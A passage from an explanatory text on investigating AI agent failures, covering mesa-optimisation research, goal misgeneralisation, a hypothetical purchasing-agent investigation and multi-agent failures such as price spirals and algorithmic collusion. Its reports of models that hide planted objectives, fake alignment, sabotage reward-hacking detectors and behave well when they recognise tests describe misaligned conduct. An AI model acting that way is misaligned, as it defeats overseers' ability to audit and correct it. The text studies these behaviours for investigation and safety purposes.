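A year later, part of the same team traced the planning through the network's weights and found a mechanism that chooses between routes (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them carry routes. Some weights extend a route square by square. If the route runs into a wall, the same weights pass a negative signal back along it and erase it. When two routes for a box compete, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression,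 both routes stayed active. Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The team found the same main components in four more networks it had trained separately.

The 2025 paper concludes that mesa-optimisers which act as agents exist, and that this network is one. The network's learned values differ slightly from its reward. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step in training, so a correct estimate of a route's value would fall as the route got longer. The strength of a route in the network does not depend on length in this way. The agent takes short routes because a short route usually finishes growing first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. The network's representation of value contains no preference for short routes, although an observer would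 have inferred one from the agent's behaviour.

It is debatable whether this meets the 2019 definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. According to the paper, the network encodes value in the strength of the routes themselves, not in a separate representation of the goal. The network also has only 1.29 million weights and plays a game in which everything relevant is visible on a grid. Taufeeque and colleagues say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise for a goal.

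### Optimisation inside transformers

Other research looked for optimisers in transformers, the kind of network that language models use. A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposed that the network does this by running a small training procedure of its own as it processes the text. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to transformers trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, and called the learned procedure a mesa-optimiser.

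Their sequences came from simulated systems. In the simplest, each state *s*ₜ largely determines the next. A good way to predict the next state is to find a matrix Φ for which Φ*s*ₜ has been close to *s*ₜ₊₁ so far, which means making this sum small:

*L*(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖*s*ₜ₊₁ − Φ*s*ₜ‖²

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single simplified layer with the right weights makes the same prediction as one step of gradient descent on this sum. One step replaces Φ with Φ − *η*∇*L*(Φ), where *η* sets the size of the step and ∇*L* points in the direction in which the error rises fastest. The layer can do this only if each position in the sequence holds both the current state and the previous one. In networks they had trained, a probe could recover the previous state almost perfectly from the first layer's output, as the theory predicted.

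Training may not find suitable weights even if they exist. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proved that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to implement one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition. It also proved that this mesa-optimiser recovers the true pattern in the data only under a stronger condition. So even in this simple setting, training can produce an optimiser that is not good enough for its task.

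Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubted that any of this describes real language models. The weights in the theoretical construction would leave more than 99.99% of the entries in some matrices at zero if applied to LLaMa-7B, a model trained on ordinary text, but the model's actual matrices are much less sparse. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples also gives the same result in any order, while a language model's answers can change when someone reorders the examples in its prompt. Shen and colleagues call the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis. Their argument from order excludes only procedures that ignore order, so a language model could still be running an optimisation procedure that is sensitive to it.

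*MesaNet* (2025) describes a network whose layers are designed to solve a fitting problem of this sort. Because engineers built this optimiser into the network, it is not a mesa-optimiser, and its success is not evidence about what training produces on its own.

None of this work helps much with the March order, even where the results are firm. A procedure that fits a matrix to recent numbers has a mathematical objective, but that objective is unrelated to how many boxes a warehouse should hold.

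### How far ahead language models plan

Studies of language models have looked for something closer to planning in the ordinary sense. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model plans latently if its internal representation of a later word causes it to produce that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, they found that this ability increased with size. When the models completed rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that even the smallest models it tested did some planning in rhymes and question answering, though their planning was weaker.

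Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show how much the answer can depend on the method. They gave models the first line of a couplet, ending for instance in "fright", and examined the activations at the line break, before the models wrote the second line. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from these activations, and did so better in larger models. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. A model that relied on the information stored there should have switched rhymes. Only Gemma-3-27B did, in 63% of samples at the best layer (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%, with only five pairs of prompts). Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever switched, because they kept referring back to the last word of the first line. An investigator with only a probe would have concluded that all three models planned at the line break, although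 Qwen and Llama made almost no use of the rhyme information there.

A search also needs alternatives to compare. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information a model's internal states share with its later output. The states carried information about distant words when the task required it, and mainly about the next word when it didn't. They also retained some information about correct answers that the model did not give. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that the measure is suitable for comparisons and does not directly detect planning. A model can also hold information about an alternative without weighing it against the answer it chooses.

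Language models can therefore prepare a word or a rhyme in advance. These experiments do not show that a model compares plans against an internal objective. They also concern single lines and short tasks, whereas a purchasing agent works over weeks.

### Models that learned the wrong aim

The evidence that training can produce the wrong aim is stronger, and it doesn't depend on finding a search process inside the agent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known demonstration. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it after training, the agent often ran past the coin to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. Moving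 the coin in even a small share of the training levels made this mistake much less common.

CoinRun is a simple game, and the experimenters already knew which two objectives they wanted to separate. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder problem, closer to an investigator's. The researchers trained a language model to give whatever answers the scoring program used in training would rate highly, including answers that exploited the program's flaws. They taught the model about these flaws through invented documents, one of which claimed that such programs give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit even flaws it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

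Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three that had its weights and training data identified the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, and failed. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and an objective planted using documents may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. But the exercise suggests that an investigator who can only question an agent is at a serious disadvantage.

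A learned tendency can also spread beyond the tasks where training rewarded it. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious requests and to pretend to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

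When the training instructions told the model that exploiting the loopholes was acceptable, it still exploited them, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. Two models can therefore earn their reward in much the same way and still behave quite differently elsewhere, so an investigator who finds reward hacking in an agent's record has good reason to examine its other work. Thaman's benchmark, described earlier, counted shortcuts only within its own tasks, so it doesn't show whether models that cheat often also misbehave in other ways.

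### Testing the purchasing agent

Investigators could use a procedure based on these experiments to examine the March order. The counts below are invented, but a real investigation could produce counts of the same kind.

The investigator first lists the objectives that could explain the order, including the intended one, and writes down what each would lead the agent to do in various situations. She has to do this before the tests, since afterwards she could easily invent an objective that fits whatever the agent did. She obtains the same version of the model, with the same instructions, tools and memory, and connects it to a simulated company. A fixed price list replaces the wholesaler's agent, so the two agents can't influence each other. Because the model's output varies by chance, she runs each situation 40 times and counts the runs in which the agent orders boxes for one range of chairs.

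| Situation | Meet demand at least cost | Keep the warehouse full | Win large discounts | Buy ahead of rising prices | Runs with an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range still selling, shelves half empty, steady prices, no discount | Order | Order | No order | No order | 39 of 40 |
| Range dropped, shelves half empty, steady prices, no discount | No order | Order | No order | No order | 34 of 40 |
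| Range dropped, shelves full, steady prices, 40% discount | No order | No order | Order | No order | 3 of 40 |
| Range dropped, shelves full, rising prices, no discount | No order | No order | No order | Order | 5 of 40 |

Keeping the warehouse full is the only objective on the list that predicts all four results reasonably well. The second situation matters most because it distinguishes that objective from the intended one. The agent ordered useless boxes in 85% of runs there (95% confidence interval roughly 71% to 93%). Sales had always grown in training, so only the first of the four situations resembled it.

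The agent might still have been aiming to meet demand without understanding that the range had been discontinued. The investigator therefore gives it the same records and asks how many boxes the range will need next month. It correctly answers "none" in 38 of 40 runs. She then repeats the second situation with an added instruction not to buy boxes for discontinued products, and the agent orders them in only 2 of 40 runs. It evidently had the skill to comply. If it had given wrong answers or ignored the instruction, she would have had to take lack of skill much more seriously as an explanation. The second check also shows that a one-line instruction from the software company or the clerk would have prevented most of these orders, if either had known it was needed.

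Another possibility is that the agent has a simple habit of placing an order whenever a shelf is half empty, without aiming at anything. To test this, the investigator disables the usual ordering page. The agent can still get boxes by registering with a new supplier or requesting a transfer from another depot, though both are less convenient. A habit tied to the ordering page would now fail, but in 26 of 40 runs the agent fills the shelves by one of the other routes. This is fairly good evidence of a learned objective, because several different kinds of action serve the same result.

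The investigator next reads what the model wrote in the 34 runs where it ordered boxes for the dropped range at steady prices. In 20 of them, the reasoning mentions restoring stock to its normal level. In ten, it cites expected sales of the chairs, although the agent gave the right forecast when asked directly. In four, it gives no reason. She shouldn't accept any of this without a test, because information can be present without having any effect, which is also why Ma and Rui did not rely on their probes. In the ten runs that cite sales, she replaces the forecast in the text with a statement that nobody will buy the chairs, then lets the model continue. It still places the order in eight of them, so in those eight the sales forecast was probably not the reason for the order.

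If the laboratory cooperates, its researchers can follow the steps that Bush and colleagues used. They would look for activations that represent the future level of stock, check whether several possible orders appear and compete before the agent commits to one, and alter the represented stock level to see whether the order changes as predicted. The last step is needed because finding the activations would show only that the network contains the information, not that it uses it to choose an order. To call the agent a mesa-optimiser, the researchers would also need evidence that the network compares alternatives by some value it represents. Researchers have come close to this for a Sokoban player, but doing the same for a large language model deployed in a company would be much harder.

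### What the tests can establish

The 34 orders in 40 runs suggest that this version of the agent, with these instructions, will usually buy boxes for a dropped range when the shelves are low. To explain the March order, the investigator also has to check that the shelves were low at the time and that nothing else in the records, such as rising prices, explains the purchase better.

A test in which nothing goes wrong is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the agent had placed no useless orders in 40 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. A fault that occurs in one run in fifty would not appear in about 45% of 40-run tests. A deceptively aligned agent might also behave well because it recognises the test. The investigator can reduce this risk by making the simulation as realistic as possible, but she can't be sure she has eliminated it.

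More trials of this kind would improve her predictions but would not prove that the agent had a mesa-objective. A large enough collection of habits could still explain the results, although it would have to be more elaborate to account for the test with the blocked ordering page. The problem of unidentifiability also remains, because the agent might be trying to fill the warehouse, keep a figure on a stock report high or avoid low-stock warnings, and all three objectives would have produced the orders in the table. A further test, such as disconnecting the warnings, could separate these objectives, but other candidates would remain.

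### Whether the strict definition is worth keeping

The investigator may not need to show that the agent is a mesa-optimiser. She has found that it fills shelves regardless of demand, that it understood the demand, and that it will use different means to the same end. These findings are enough to explain the behaviour and to identify who could have prevented it. If the strict definition of mesa-optimisation requires evidence that nobody can obtain for a deployed agent, "learned objective" seems to be the better term.

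People also use the strict term loosely, which supports her. *Institutional AI* describes mesa-optimisation as models becoming internal optimisers whose objectives diverge from the goals of training, but in the 2019 account a mesa-optimiser can be robustly aligned. Von Oswald and colleagues apply the term to a procedure that fits equations to a sequence, while Taufeeque and colleagues study a network that pursues a goal through its actions. If an expert used the term in court without explaining it, the court would not know which of these the expert meant.

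The strict definition also excludes cases that matter just as much. Suppose the agent had written in its reasoning that it could place three possible orders, that the largest would fill the most shelves, and that it would therefore choose that one. It would have searched for the plan that best served the wrong aim, and the bakery would still have found no boxes left, but the definition would exclude the case because the search was in text.

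Whether a network actually searches may still matter. If it does, blocking one harmful action may only lead it to find another, and more computing time may make it better at finding them. Understanding the mechanism can also allow predictions and repairs that behavioural tests can't provide. The 2025 Sokoban team got a network trained on 10-by-10 grids to solve a 40-by-40 puzzle by making the weights that extend routes 1.4 times stronger. A laboratory that understood a purchasing model that well might be able to correct the model's aim directly, instead of guessing which situations to add to its training.

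These are mainly advantages for developers, who have the weights and can study them for months. An investigator can test directly whether the agent finds other routes, as the investigator here did by disabling the ordering page. For her purposes, the objection is largely right. She should report a learned objective, along with the situations she tested and the counts, and call the agent a mesa-optimiser only if someone has examined the network and found a search process in it.

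## How agents with different owners produce outcomes nobody designed

The investigator's tests used a fixed price list in place of the wholesaler's agent, so they could not show whether a price spiral between the two agents had added to the March order. To find out, she needs to know what happens when the two agents run together.

### When every agent meets its own specification

A more exact definition of an interaction effect, an outcome that no agent would produce alone, comes from Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*. They start with a global specification *G*, which describes what the designer wants from the whole system. An agent usually can't work from *G* directly, because it sees only part of the situation, and because nobody can calculate which individual actions will add up to the right result. The designer therefore gives each agent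 a local specification, *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on. Something has emerged from the interaction if

*L*₁ and *L*₂ and … and *L*ₙ are all satisfied, but *G* is not.

Altmann and colleagues built two small grid worlds in which agents produce outcomes nobody designed. In the first, two agents have to collect a set of coins in as few steps as possible, and each heads for the coin nearest to it. An agent that reaches its coin too late sets off for the next one, and can end up following the other agent around the whole grid without collecting anything. In the second world, each agent has to pass through the same doorway to reach its target. Either agent could walk straight through alone, but when both take the shortest path, they arrive at the same moment and block each other until the run ends after 30 steps.

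The researchers trained the learning agents separately, to imitate a factory that buys agents from different vendors. The chasing occurred in 15 of 20 random arrangements of coins. The researchers could prevent both problems by changing what each agent was told or rewarded for. For example, sending one agent on a short detour before it approached the doorway let both agents reach their targets in 13 steps on average. These are toy worlds, and in the second only six of ten training runs produced a working agent, but they show that a fault can lie in how someone divided a task even when every agent does its part.

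This definition assumes that somebody has a global specification, but the furniture maker and the wholesaler don't share one. Each wrote instructions for its own agent with its own interests in mind. For agents with different owners, the standard has to come from somewhere else, such as a contract, the law or an outcome that both owners would have rejected in advance. The investigator should therefore say whose expectations the outcome violated. The March order was a failure for the furniture maker, but the wholesaler sold many boxes. Neither company's specification included the bakery's need for boxes.

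The strict definition also excludes mixed cases, in which one of the agents has also departed from its own specification. For example, a price spiral would not qualify if the furniture maker's agent was already filling shelves regardless of demand.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' objectives and whether cooperation between them is wanted. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same objective but choose actions that don't fit together. Conflict occurs when their objectives partly differ and they miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where they ought to compete.

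To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance. They trained another on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the left. When the two copies had to clear a path together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with two of 40 for copies without this training. Each trained copy followed the correct rule for its country, so testing it in that country alone would have revealed no problem.

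One example of conflict is an experiment by Piatti and colleagues, in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. When one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, each of which can contribute to several types of failure. Agents may hold private information, form networks through which small changes spread, react to one another in unstable ways or be unable to make credible promises. Competition may select for undesirable traits, a group may acquire goals or abilities that no member has, and attackers may find new vulnerabilities. The March price spiral is clearly a case of unstable reactions, but it is harder to assign to one of the three types of failure. Whether it counts as conflict depends on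 whether the wholesaler also ended up worse off than it needed to be, for instance by losing the bakery as a customer.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019), an earlier classification of five kinds of failure, puts more weight on how one agent's model of the world fails to account for others. In accidental steering, several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. In coordination failure, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. The other three involve an opponent, who may exploit gaps in the victim's model, feed the victim false or selected information, or take control of the system it runs on. An investigator should rule out these three before concluding that an outcome was an accident.

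Accidental steering can be as simple as crossing a threshold. Suppose three buyers each decide that they can safely take 40% of a wholesaler's weekly stock. Each would be right if it were the only buyer, but together they want 120%. Manheim stresses that the failing agent does not, or cannot, trigger the failure by itself. His definition also requires that an agent's behaviour damages its own results because of what others do. It therefore excludes successful collusion, in which the agents benefit at their customers' expense.

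### The $23 million book about flies

The clearest real case of accidental steering involves two simple pricing rules. In April 2011 two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. The biologist Michael Eisen describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how a colleague tried to buy one and found that the cheaper copy cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen followed the prices and found that once a day profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

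Both rules make commercial sense. The first makes profnath the cheapest seller by a tiny margin. To explain the second, Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have the book and would have had to buy a copy from another seller if a customer ordered it. Bordeebook had many more customer ratings than most sellers, so it could hope that some buyers would pay extra.

Together, the rules multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684 in every round, an increase of about 27%. After *n* rounds, a starting price *p* has become

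*p* × 1.2684ⁿ

A book that starts at $100 costs about $1,080 after ten rounds and $11,600 after twenty. It passes $23 million in round 52, which takes less than eight weeks at one round a day. The prices Eisen recorded are consistent with his two factors. The more expensive copy was $3,536,675.57 on the second day, and eight more rounds at those factors bring it to within about $50 of the peak, $23,698,655.93, which the book reached on 18 April. The next day profnath's price was $106.23, and bordeebook soon followed with $134.97. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) attributes the correction to profnath noticing what had happened.

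The prices rise whenever the product of the two factors is greater than one. Any rival that always charged more than 0.17% above profnath's price would therefore have set off a spiral, though a slower one if its markup was smaller than bordeebook's. If bordeebook had charged a fixed $100, profnath would have stayed at $99.83. A price limit in either program would also have stopped the rise, and Eisen notes that neither had one.

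Nobody seems to have lost anything in this episode, and an absurd price for a book is easy to spot. But two agents may be able to keep a price 10% too high, which is much harder to notice.

### How high prices can last without an agreement

Companies that secretly agree to keep prices high are colluding explicitly. In tacit collusion, they never communicate, but each keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate if it lowers its price.

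Suppose two companies sell the same kind of box. Each earns 10 a round if both charge low prices and 15 a round if both charge high prices. If one undercuts the other, it earns 20 in that round because it takes most of the customers. The other then charges low prices for good, so both earn 10 a round from then on.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much a company values later profits. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the share of its value that a profit keeps if it arrives one round later. Keeping the price high is worth 15 + 15*δ* + 15*δ*² + …, which adds up to 15/(1 − *δ*). Undercutting is worth 20 now plus 10 in every later round, or 20 + 10*δ*/(1 − *δ*). High prices hold if

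15/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 20 + 10*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 15 ≥ 20 − 10*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 0.5.

| Discount factor (*δ*) | Value of keeping the price high | Value of undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21.4 | 24.3 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 150 | 110 |

When software changes prices every hour, a profit in the next round is worth almost as much as a profit now, so *δ* is close to one and high prices are easier to sustain. But the calculation does not show that prices will rise, because low prices are also stable if both companies expect them. Researchers therefore had to run experiments to find out what learning agents would do.

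### Pricing programs that learned to retaliate

The best-known experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), had pairs of programs set prices for competing products in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. They started with no knowledge of the market, could not communicate and were not instructed to collude.

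A Q-learning program keeps a table with an entry for each price it could charge in each situation. Here a situation consisted of the two prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices there were 225 situations and 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every round the program corrects one entry:

new entry = (1 − *α*) × old entry + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best entry for the next situation)

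The learning rate *α* sets how much weight the program gives new experience. The program picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest entry.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, each lasting until both programs' strategies had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. They measured profit on a scale where 0% is the profit from ordinary competition and 100% is the profit a monopolist would make. The average was between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings.

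High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program may have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested programs in settings where retaliation was useless or impossible. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and up to 12 points of the remaining 16% could come from the coarse list of permitted prices. Programs with no memory of past prices also made only modest gains. So the programs could learn to compete when retaliation couldn't deter price cuts, but when it could, they learned to answer a cut with a period of low prices, followed by a gradual return to the old level. The gain shrank with more competitors but was still substantial with three or four.

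The main weakness of the experiment is its length. With typical settings, a session took about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is 97 years at one price change an hour, although prices began to rise much earlier. A company would have to train such a program in a simulation, which might not resemble its real market.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret, because companies rarely disclose how their pricing software works. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing programs widely in 2017. As Hammond and colleagues report, Assad and colleagues found in 2020 that adoption increased profit margins by 9% in markets with more than one station, and by 28% in those with exactly two. The much larger effect in two-station markets is what one would expect from tacit collusion, which is easier with only one rival to watch, although better software might also raise margins without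 any coordination, by predicting demand. Hammond and colleagues think the results strongly suggest collusion, which seems fair, though nobody has observed the programs retaliating as they did in the laboratory.

### Language models as pricing agents

A language model can set prices without first being trained for the task. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into a market like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw all the prices from previous rounds and its own sales, but not the formula that determined demand. Its instructions, written in everyday language, were to maximise long-term profit. They did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was also a computer program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

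Prices quickly rose above the competitive level under two versions of the instructions, but how far they rose depended on a few lines. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. The first brought profits close to those of a monopolist. A manager could easily have written either version without expecting it to affect competition.

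Agents with the first version wrote more in their reasoning about avoiding price wars, which is a possible explanation for the difference. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation to an earlier round, replaced an agent's reasoning with text about avoiding a price war, and let it continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The investigator used the same method on the purchasing agent's reasoning. The pricing agents also tended to respond to low prices with low prices of their own over several rounds, though the effect gradually faded.

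Nobody knows what in a model's training makes it tend to avoid price wars. If the tendency comes from the laboratory's training, then both the model and the interaction between agents cause the high prices, and the laboratory contributed to an outcome in a market it may not have known about.

The paper's August 2026 revision reports similar results with GPT-5.2, with random variation in the market, and with companies that use different pricing agents. Other researchers doubt how well the effect would hold outside such simulations. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that experiments usually have identical or nearly identical agents compete in very simple markets. In its model, collusion is harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other. If the companies in the box example had discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4, the less patient one would get 25 from keeping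 its price high and 26.7 from undercutting, so it would undercut however patient its rival was.

Researchers are still studying how the effect changes when competitors use models from different laboratories, for example in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). Agents can also coordinate on things other than prices. *Institutional AI* sets out to replicate an experiment in which companies run by language models divided several product markets among themselves without communicating directly. It also describes work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that exploited the biases of customers' shopping agents. Such an arrangement could disadvantage a purchasing agent like the furniture maker's even if no supplier planned it.

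Researchers also disagree about what to call collusion. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) applies the term when independent programs learn to charge more than the competitive price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) also defines it by outcome, but only where nobody designed the programs to collude. Calvano and colleagues also require a system of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable. The broader definition captures the harm to customers, who pay too much whether or not such a system exists, but the narrower one is more useful for predicting what a company could do about it. A company whose agent charges too much by mistake can earn more by correcting it, but if rivals retaliate against price cuts, the company may lose money by doing so.

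### The crash of 6 May 2010

When programs trade within fractions of a second, their reactions can build up before anyone has time to step in. On 6 May 2010 the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell far faster than people can, accounted for much of the increase.

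Hammond and colleagues cite this flash crash as one of the best-known examples of a feedback loop among automated agents. They report that later studies, including one by Kirilenko and colleagues in 2017, concluded that the high-frequency programs did not cause the crash. But it is widely accepted that the programs contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances between buyers and sellers.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the programs may have made the fall faster or deeper without starting it. An investigator who asks only what started a crash could therefore clear every trading program. If she asks only what made it worse, she could blame firms that were reacting to somebody else's trades. Working out what made it worse also takes different evidence, because she would have to estimate how far prices would have fallen if the programs had traded more slowly or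 stayed out.

Such a crash can also happen without the programs communicating. If many of them follow similar strategies and respond to the same signal, they will try to sell at the same time. Hammond and colleagues warn that this could become more common if a few AI models make the decisions for many apparently independent traders. Deliberate manipulation can produce similar patterns. Manheim describes traders who illegally place orders they intend to cancel, to trick other programs into buying or selling. The logs of the tricked programs would show them responding to the market as designed.

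### What each owner could have found out alone

According to Hammond and colleagues, developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will meet others in use. A test against a fixed partner could not have revealed the book spiral, the blocked doorway or the confusion over ambulances. The owners might still have learned something without each other's help.

The furniture maker, for instance, could have measured how its agent responds to prices. Suppose the agent increases its orders by 15% when prices rise by 10%. The company doesn't know how the wholesaler's agent works, but it can calculate which responses would be dangerous. If the wholesaler's agent raises prices by 0.6% for every 1% increase in orders, a price rise of 10% leads to further rises of 9% and 8.1%, and the reaction dies out. At 0.8%, the further rises are 12% and 14.4%, and the reaction grows. The threshold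 is about 0.67%. The company could then have asked the wholesaler whether its prices respond that strongly, or stopped its own agent from increasing orders in response to price rises. The wholesaler could have done the same calculation for its own agent.

Real agents won't respond in such exact proportions, and language models may respond differently each time. Altmann and colleagues point out that one can often simulate the result of joint actions even if one can't work out which individual actions would produce a desired result. Either company could have run its agent against several invented trading partners, including some that react strongly. The furniture maker would probably have found a spiral this way if its agent was as sensitive as in this example, though failing to find one would not prove that none could occur.

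A company could test for tacit collusion by running its pricing agent against a copy and forcing the copy to cut its price, to see whether the agent retaliates. It could also compare different wordings of the instructions, as Fish and colleagues did. It may not know the competitive price, which depends on its rivals' costs. It also has less reason to investigate than the furniture maker, which lost money in March, because a company whose agent has learned to keep prices high sees only good profits. Its customers have a reason to investigate but no access to the agent.

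The 2010 crash was the hardest of these cases to test for. A trading firm could have studied how its own program behaved in a falling market, but it couldn't have reproduced thousands of other traders whose strategies were secret. Exchanges and regulators are better placed to deal with this because they can halt trading whatever caused the fall. A temporary halt was part of the response on 6 May, and Hammond and colleagues suggest similar compulsory pauses for other systems where agents react to one another.

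## How teams and populations of agents go wrong together

The pricing and trading programs in the last section had competing owners. Agents can also fail together when one company owns them all and gives them a common task, or when they only share a file or a chat channel.

### Which agents work together today

By mid-2026 many organisations had several agents, but few had deliberately connected them into teams, according to Reid and colleagues, who consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents. The main exception was coding, where a lead agent splits up a job and starts worker agents to do the parts in parallel. Some customer-service systems pass a query from one agent to another, but usually only one agent is active at a time and it receives the whole original request, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

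These consultations covered a selection of firms, so they can't show how common each arrangement is. Agents can also interact without anyone planning it, such as when two employees' assistants edit the same document or calendar. An investigator therefore shouldn't conclude from a company's design documents that its agents worked alone, but should find out which files, calendars and channels they shared. Laboratories have also run much larger groups, including the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the test that led to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

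### Errors passed on at hand-offs

Suppose a purchasing job passes through ten agents, and each does its part correctly 98% of the time. If any mistake spoils the result and no later agent corrects it, the job succeeds only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

| Reliability of each step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 55% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 86% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

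The same arithmetic applies to a single agent taking ten steps, so it is not in itself an argument against teams. But a hand-off also loses information, because the receiving agent has only what the sender passed on. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot forwards the request as a sentence that leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form with required fields would have prevented this, because the booking agent would have found those two fields empty and asked for the missing details.

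The assumption that nobody corrects mistakes is pessimistic, but perhaps only slightly. Reid and colleagues describe a study by Barrak of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

The most widely used classification of such failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. To develop it, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined records of agent teams at work, and their collection now holds 1,642 records from seven popular software frameworks. The teams failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. The taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

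- **System design** accounts for about 44% of the failures. Examples are an agent that disobeys its task description, repeats a step or loses the history of the conversation.
- **Misalignment between agents** accounts for about 32%. One agent ignores what another has told it, for example, or guesses when it should have asked.
- **Checking of the result** accounts for about 24%. The team finishes without anyone verifying that the output does what the user wanted.

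The shares depend on the frameworks and tasks in the collection, and the models date from 2023 to 2025. Still, an investigator who looks only for misunderstandings between agents would miss about two thirds of these failures, many of which trace back to whoever divided up the work and decided what to check.

MAST classifies failures in teams that share a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares it with a taxonomy for agents that serve separate principals and hold private information. Some failures in the second taxonomy have no counterpart in MAST. For example, an agent may never discover that another agent had the ability it needed. Conversely, MAST includes the loss of a shared conversation history, which can't happen when each agent only ever had its own.

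### One flaw in many copies

A company may try to reduce errors by asking several agents the same question and taking the majority answer. Suppose three agents each get a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, so the company pays for two extra agents without reducing errors.

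Using different models reduces shared mistakes less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues, who compared over 350 language models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they picked at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree only a third of the time.

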